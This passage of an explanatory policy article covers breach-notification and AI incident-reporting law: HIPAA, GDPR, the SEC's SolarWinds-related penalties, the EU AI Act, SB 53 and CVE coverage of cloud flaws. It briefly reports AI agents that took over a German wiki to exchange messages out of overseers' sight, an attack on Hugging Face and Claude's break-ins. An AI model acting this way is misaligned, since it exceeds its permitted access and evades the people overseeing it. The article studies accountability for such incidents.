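Under an earlier version of the rule, organisations had to notify patients only if there was a significant risk of harm. The law firm Verrill explains that this apparently gave them more room to stay silent than regulators had intended. They must now assess at least four factors, which d3rx's *The HIPAA Breach Notification Rule, Explained* lists:

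- what information was involved, and how easily somebody could identify the patients
- who received or used it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

The organisation has to keep this analysis for six years. The rule doesn't define "low probability" as a percentage, so it offers no direct way to decide whether, say, 7% is low enough.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that controls personal data to notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate a suspicion first, but must do so promptly.

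Suppose a US hospital and an EU hospital both use the mail assistant, their mail contains patients' details, and the assistant's own logs are gone. The table shows how the two laws apply to three sets of surviving evidence.

| Surviving evidence | US hospital | EU hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vendor's announcement that the assistant had a flaw | The presumption probably doesn't apply, because there is no known disclosure | Probably no duty to notify yet, but a duty to investigate |
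| A record that a stranger used the assistant's token to enter a mailbox, but not of what the stranger read | Probably has to notify patients unless it can show a low probability of compromise | Has to notify the regulator once it is reasonably certain that patients' data were affected, unless a risk to them is unlikely |
| A sent message containing patients' details, addressed to a stranger | Has to notify patients unless it can show a low probability of compromise | Has to notify the regulator unless a risk to patients is unlikely, and patients too if the risk is high |

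The laws differ most in the second case. The US hospital can't use the missing logs as an excuse, because it needs evidence that nobody read the patients' information. The EU hospital may have longer to decide whether there was a breach. But once it knows of one, it is also expected under the GDPR to show that a risk is unlikely, so the two laws lead to similar results in the third case.

Neither law presumes a breach just because a flaw existed and the logs are gone. A company in the first row could truthfully tell its customers that it had no evidence of exploitation, and it would have avoided having to notify anyone because its records were poor. Both laws partly discourage such poor record-keeping. US health law treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. The GDPR requires appropriate security, so a regulator could penalise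 a company for being unable to detect breaches.

A deployer can't rely on the supplier's account alone. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an analysis of what the AI Act requires after an incident at a supplier. The analysis argues that the supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, but the deployer still has to document what happened in its own.

### What follows from a false reassurance

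In October 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, announced penalties against four technology companies. All four had been victims of the SolarWinds attack, in which suspected Russian spies broke into organisations' networks through a tampered software update.

| Company | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described break-ins as a hypothetical risk, although it knew of two | $4 million |
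| Avaya | Said the intruder had read a "limited number" of emails, although it knew that the intruder had also reached at least 145 files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described intrusions only in generic terms, although it knew of one | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Left out what kind of code the intruder had taken and how many encrypted credentials the intruder had accessed | $990,000 |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented. In a related case, the SEC sued SolarWinds itself in 2023 over the company's statements about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The law against misleading investors has not changed, but a company might now reasonably think the SEC is less likely to bring such a case.

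All four companies knew more than they disclosed. The SEC's earlier case against Blackbaud, which makes software for charities, is closer to one in which a poor investigation led to a false reassurance. In July 2020, Blackbaud announced that a ransomware attacker had not accessed donors' bank details or social security numbers. Some staff learned within days that this was wrong but did not tell the executives responsible for the company's public statements. Blackbaud paid $3 million in 2023 to settle the charges.

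These cases show the risk of denying a compromise without enough evidence. Saying "We are not aware of any compromise" is much safer legally because it can be true even if nobody looked. The law therefore gives companies a reason to choose the wording that tells customers least. A company that knew it had never searched might still mislead people by implying that it had, but that would be harder to prove.

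The AI Act also penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the AI Office. These penalties do not cover what a company tells its customers or the press, who would have to rely on other laws, such as consumer protection or contract law.

### Reporting duties for frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models have additional duties to report serious incidents to governments.

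| Law | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |

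These laws are meant for much worse events than the theft of a pricing plan. California's definition, for instance, covers deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

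OpenAI has filed a report with the European Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission's spokesperson would not disclose when the report arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay. The spokesperson said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

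### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026, the Commission used its AI Act enforcement powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By mid-October, it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and Claude's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

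In November, the Commission was asking for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

How many incidents occurred may be the hardest of these questions to answer, because the answer depends on how thoroughly the companies searched. If the Commission had asked Anthropic on 30 July, the company would have answered three, although its files already contained a fourth. Because a developer could be fined for an incomplete answer, it has good reason to explain which runs it searched and how it chose them.

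On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its developer must secure it and report serious incidents. People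 who spoke to Bloomberg said it could also be argued that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

If the exemption applies, developers could lawfully keep quiet about some of the incidents that outsiders are least able to detect. Even if it doesn't, the Commission would still depend largely on what developers tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups urge the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims.

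### Why some flaws get no public number

A deployer can search for past attacks only if it learns that a flaw existed. Most companies learn of flaws through CVE numbers. Large vendors usually assign these numbers to flaws in their own products, so they often decide whether a flaw is listed publicly.

The CVE programme once generally excluded flaws in services that customers didn't control. Its current rules allow CVE numbers for flaws in cloud services, but they only encourage vendors to assign one, even when the flaw could cause significant harm. Microsoft could therefore decline to assign a number to the gap in Copilot's audit log.

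There are reasonable arguments for leaving such flaws out. A CVE number mainly helps people check whether they need to update a vulnerable version. Customers of a cloud service all run the version the vendor provides, so they may have nothing to install by the time they read the notice. If vendors published every fix to their own servers, security teams would have to sort through many more alerts and might miss urgent ones.

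However, customers may still need to assess the risk they faced before the fix, as with Copilot's audit log, and a hospital might have to notify patients. The CVE format already has a label for flaws that affect only hosted services, so security teams that care only about updates could filter out the extra alerts.

A CVE number alone would not give customers the information they need to search for past attacks. EchoLeak had one, and Microsoft still told customers they didn't need to do anything. Vendors could also publish a notice whenever customers might hold evidence of past attacks or might have to notify somebody else. To be useful, the notice would have to state how long the flaw was open, which records would show an attack, and whether the vendor had searched the records it holds.
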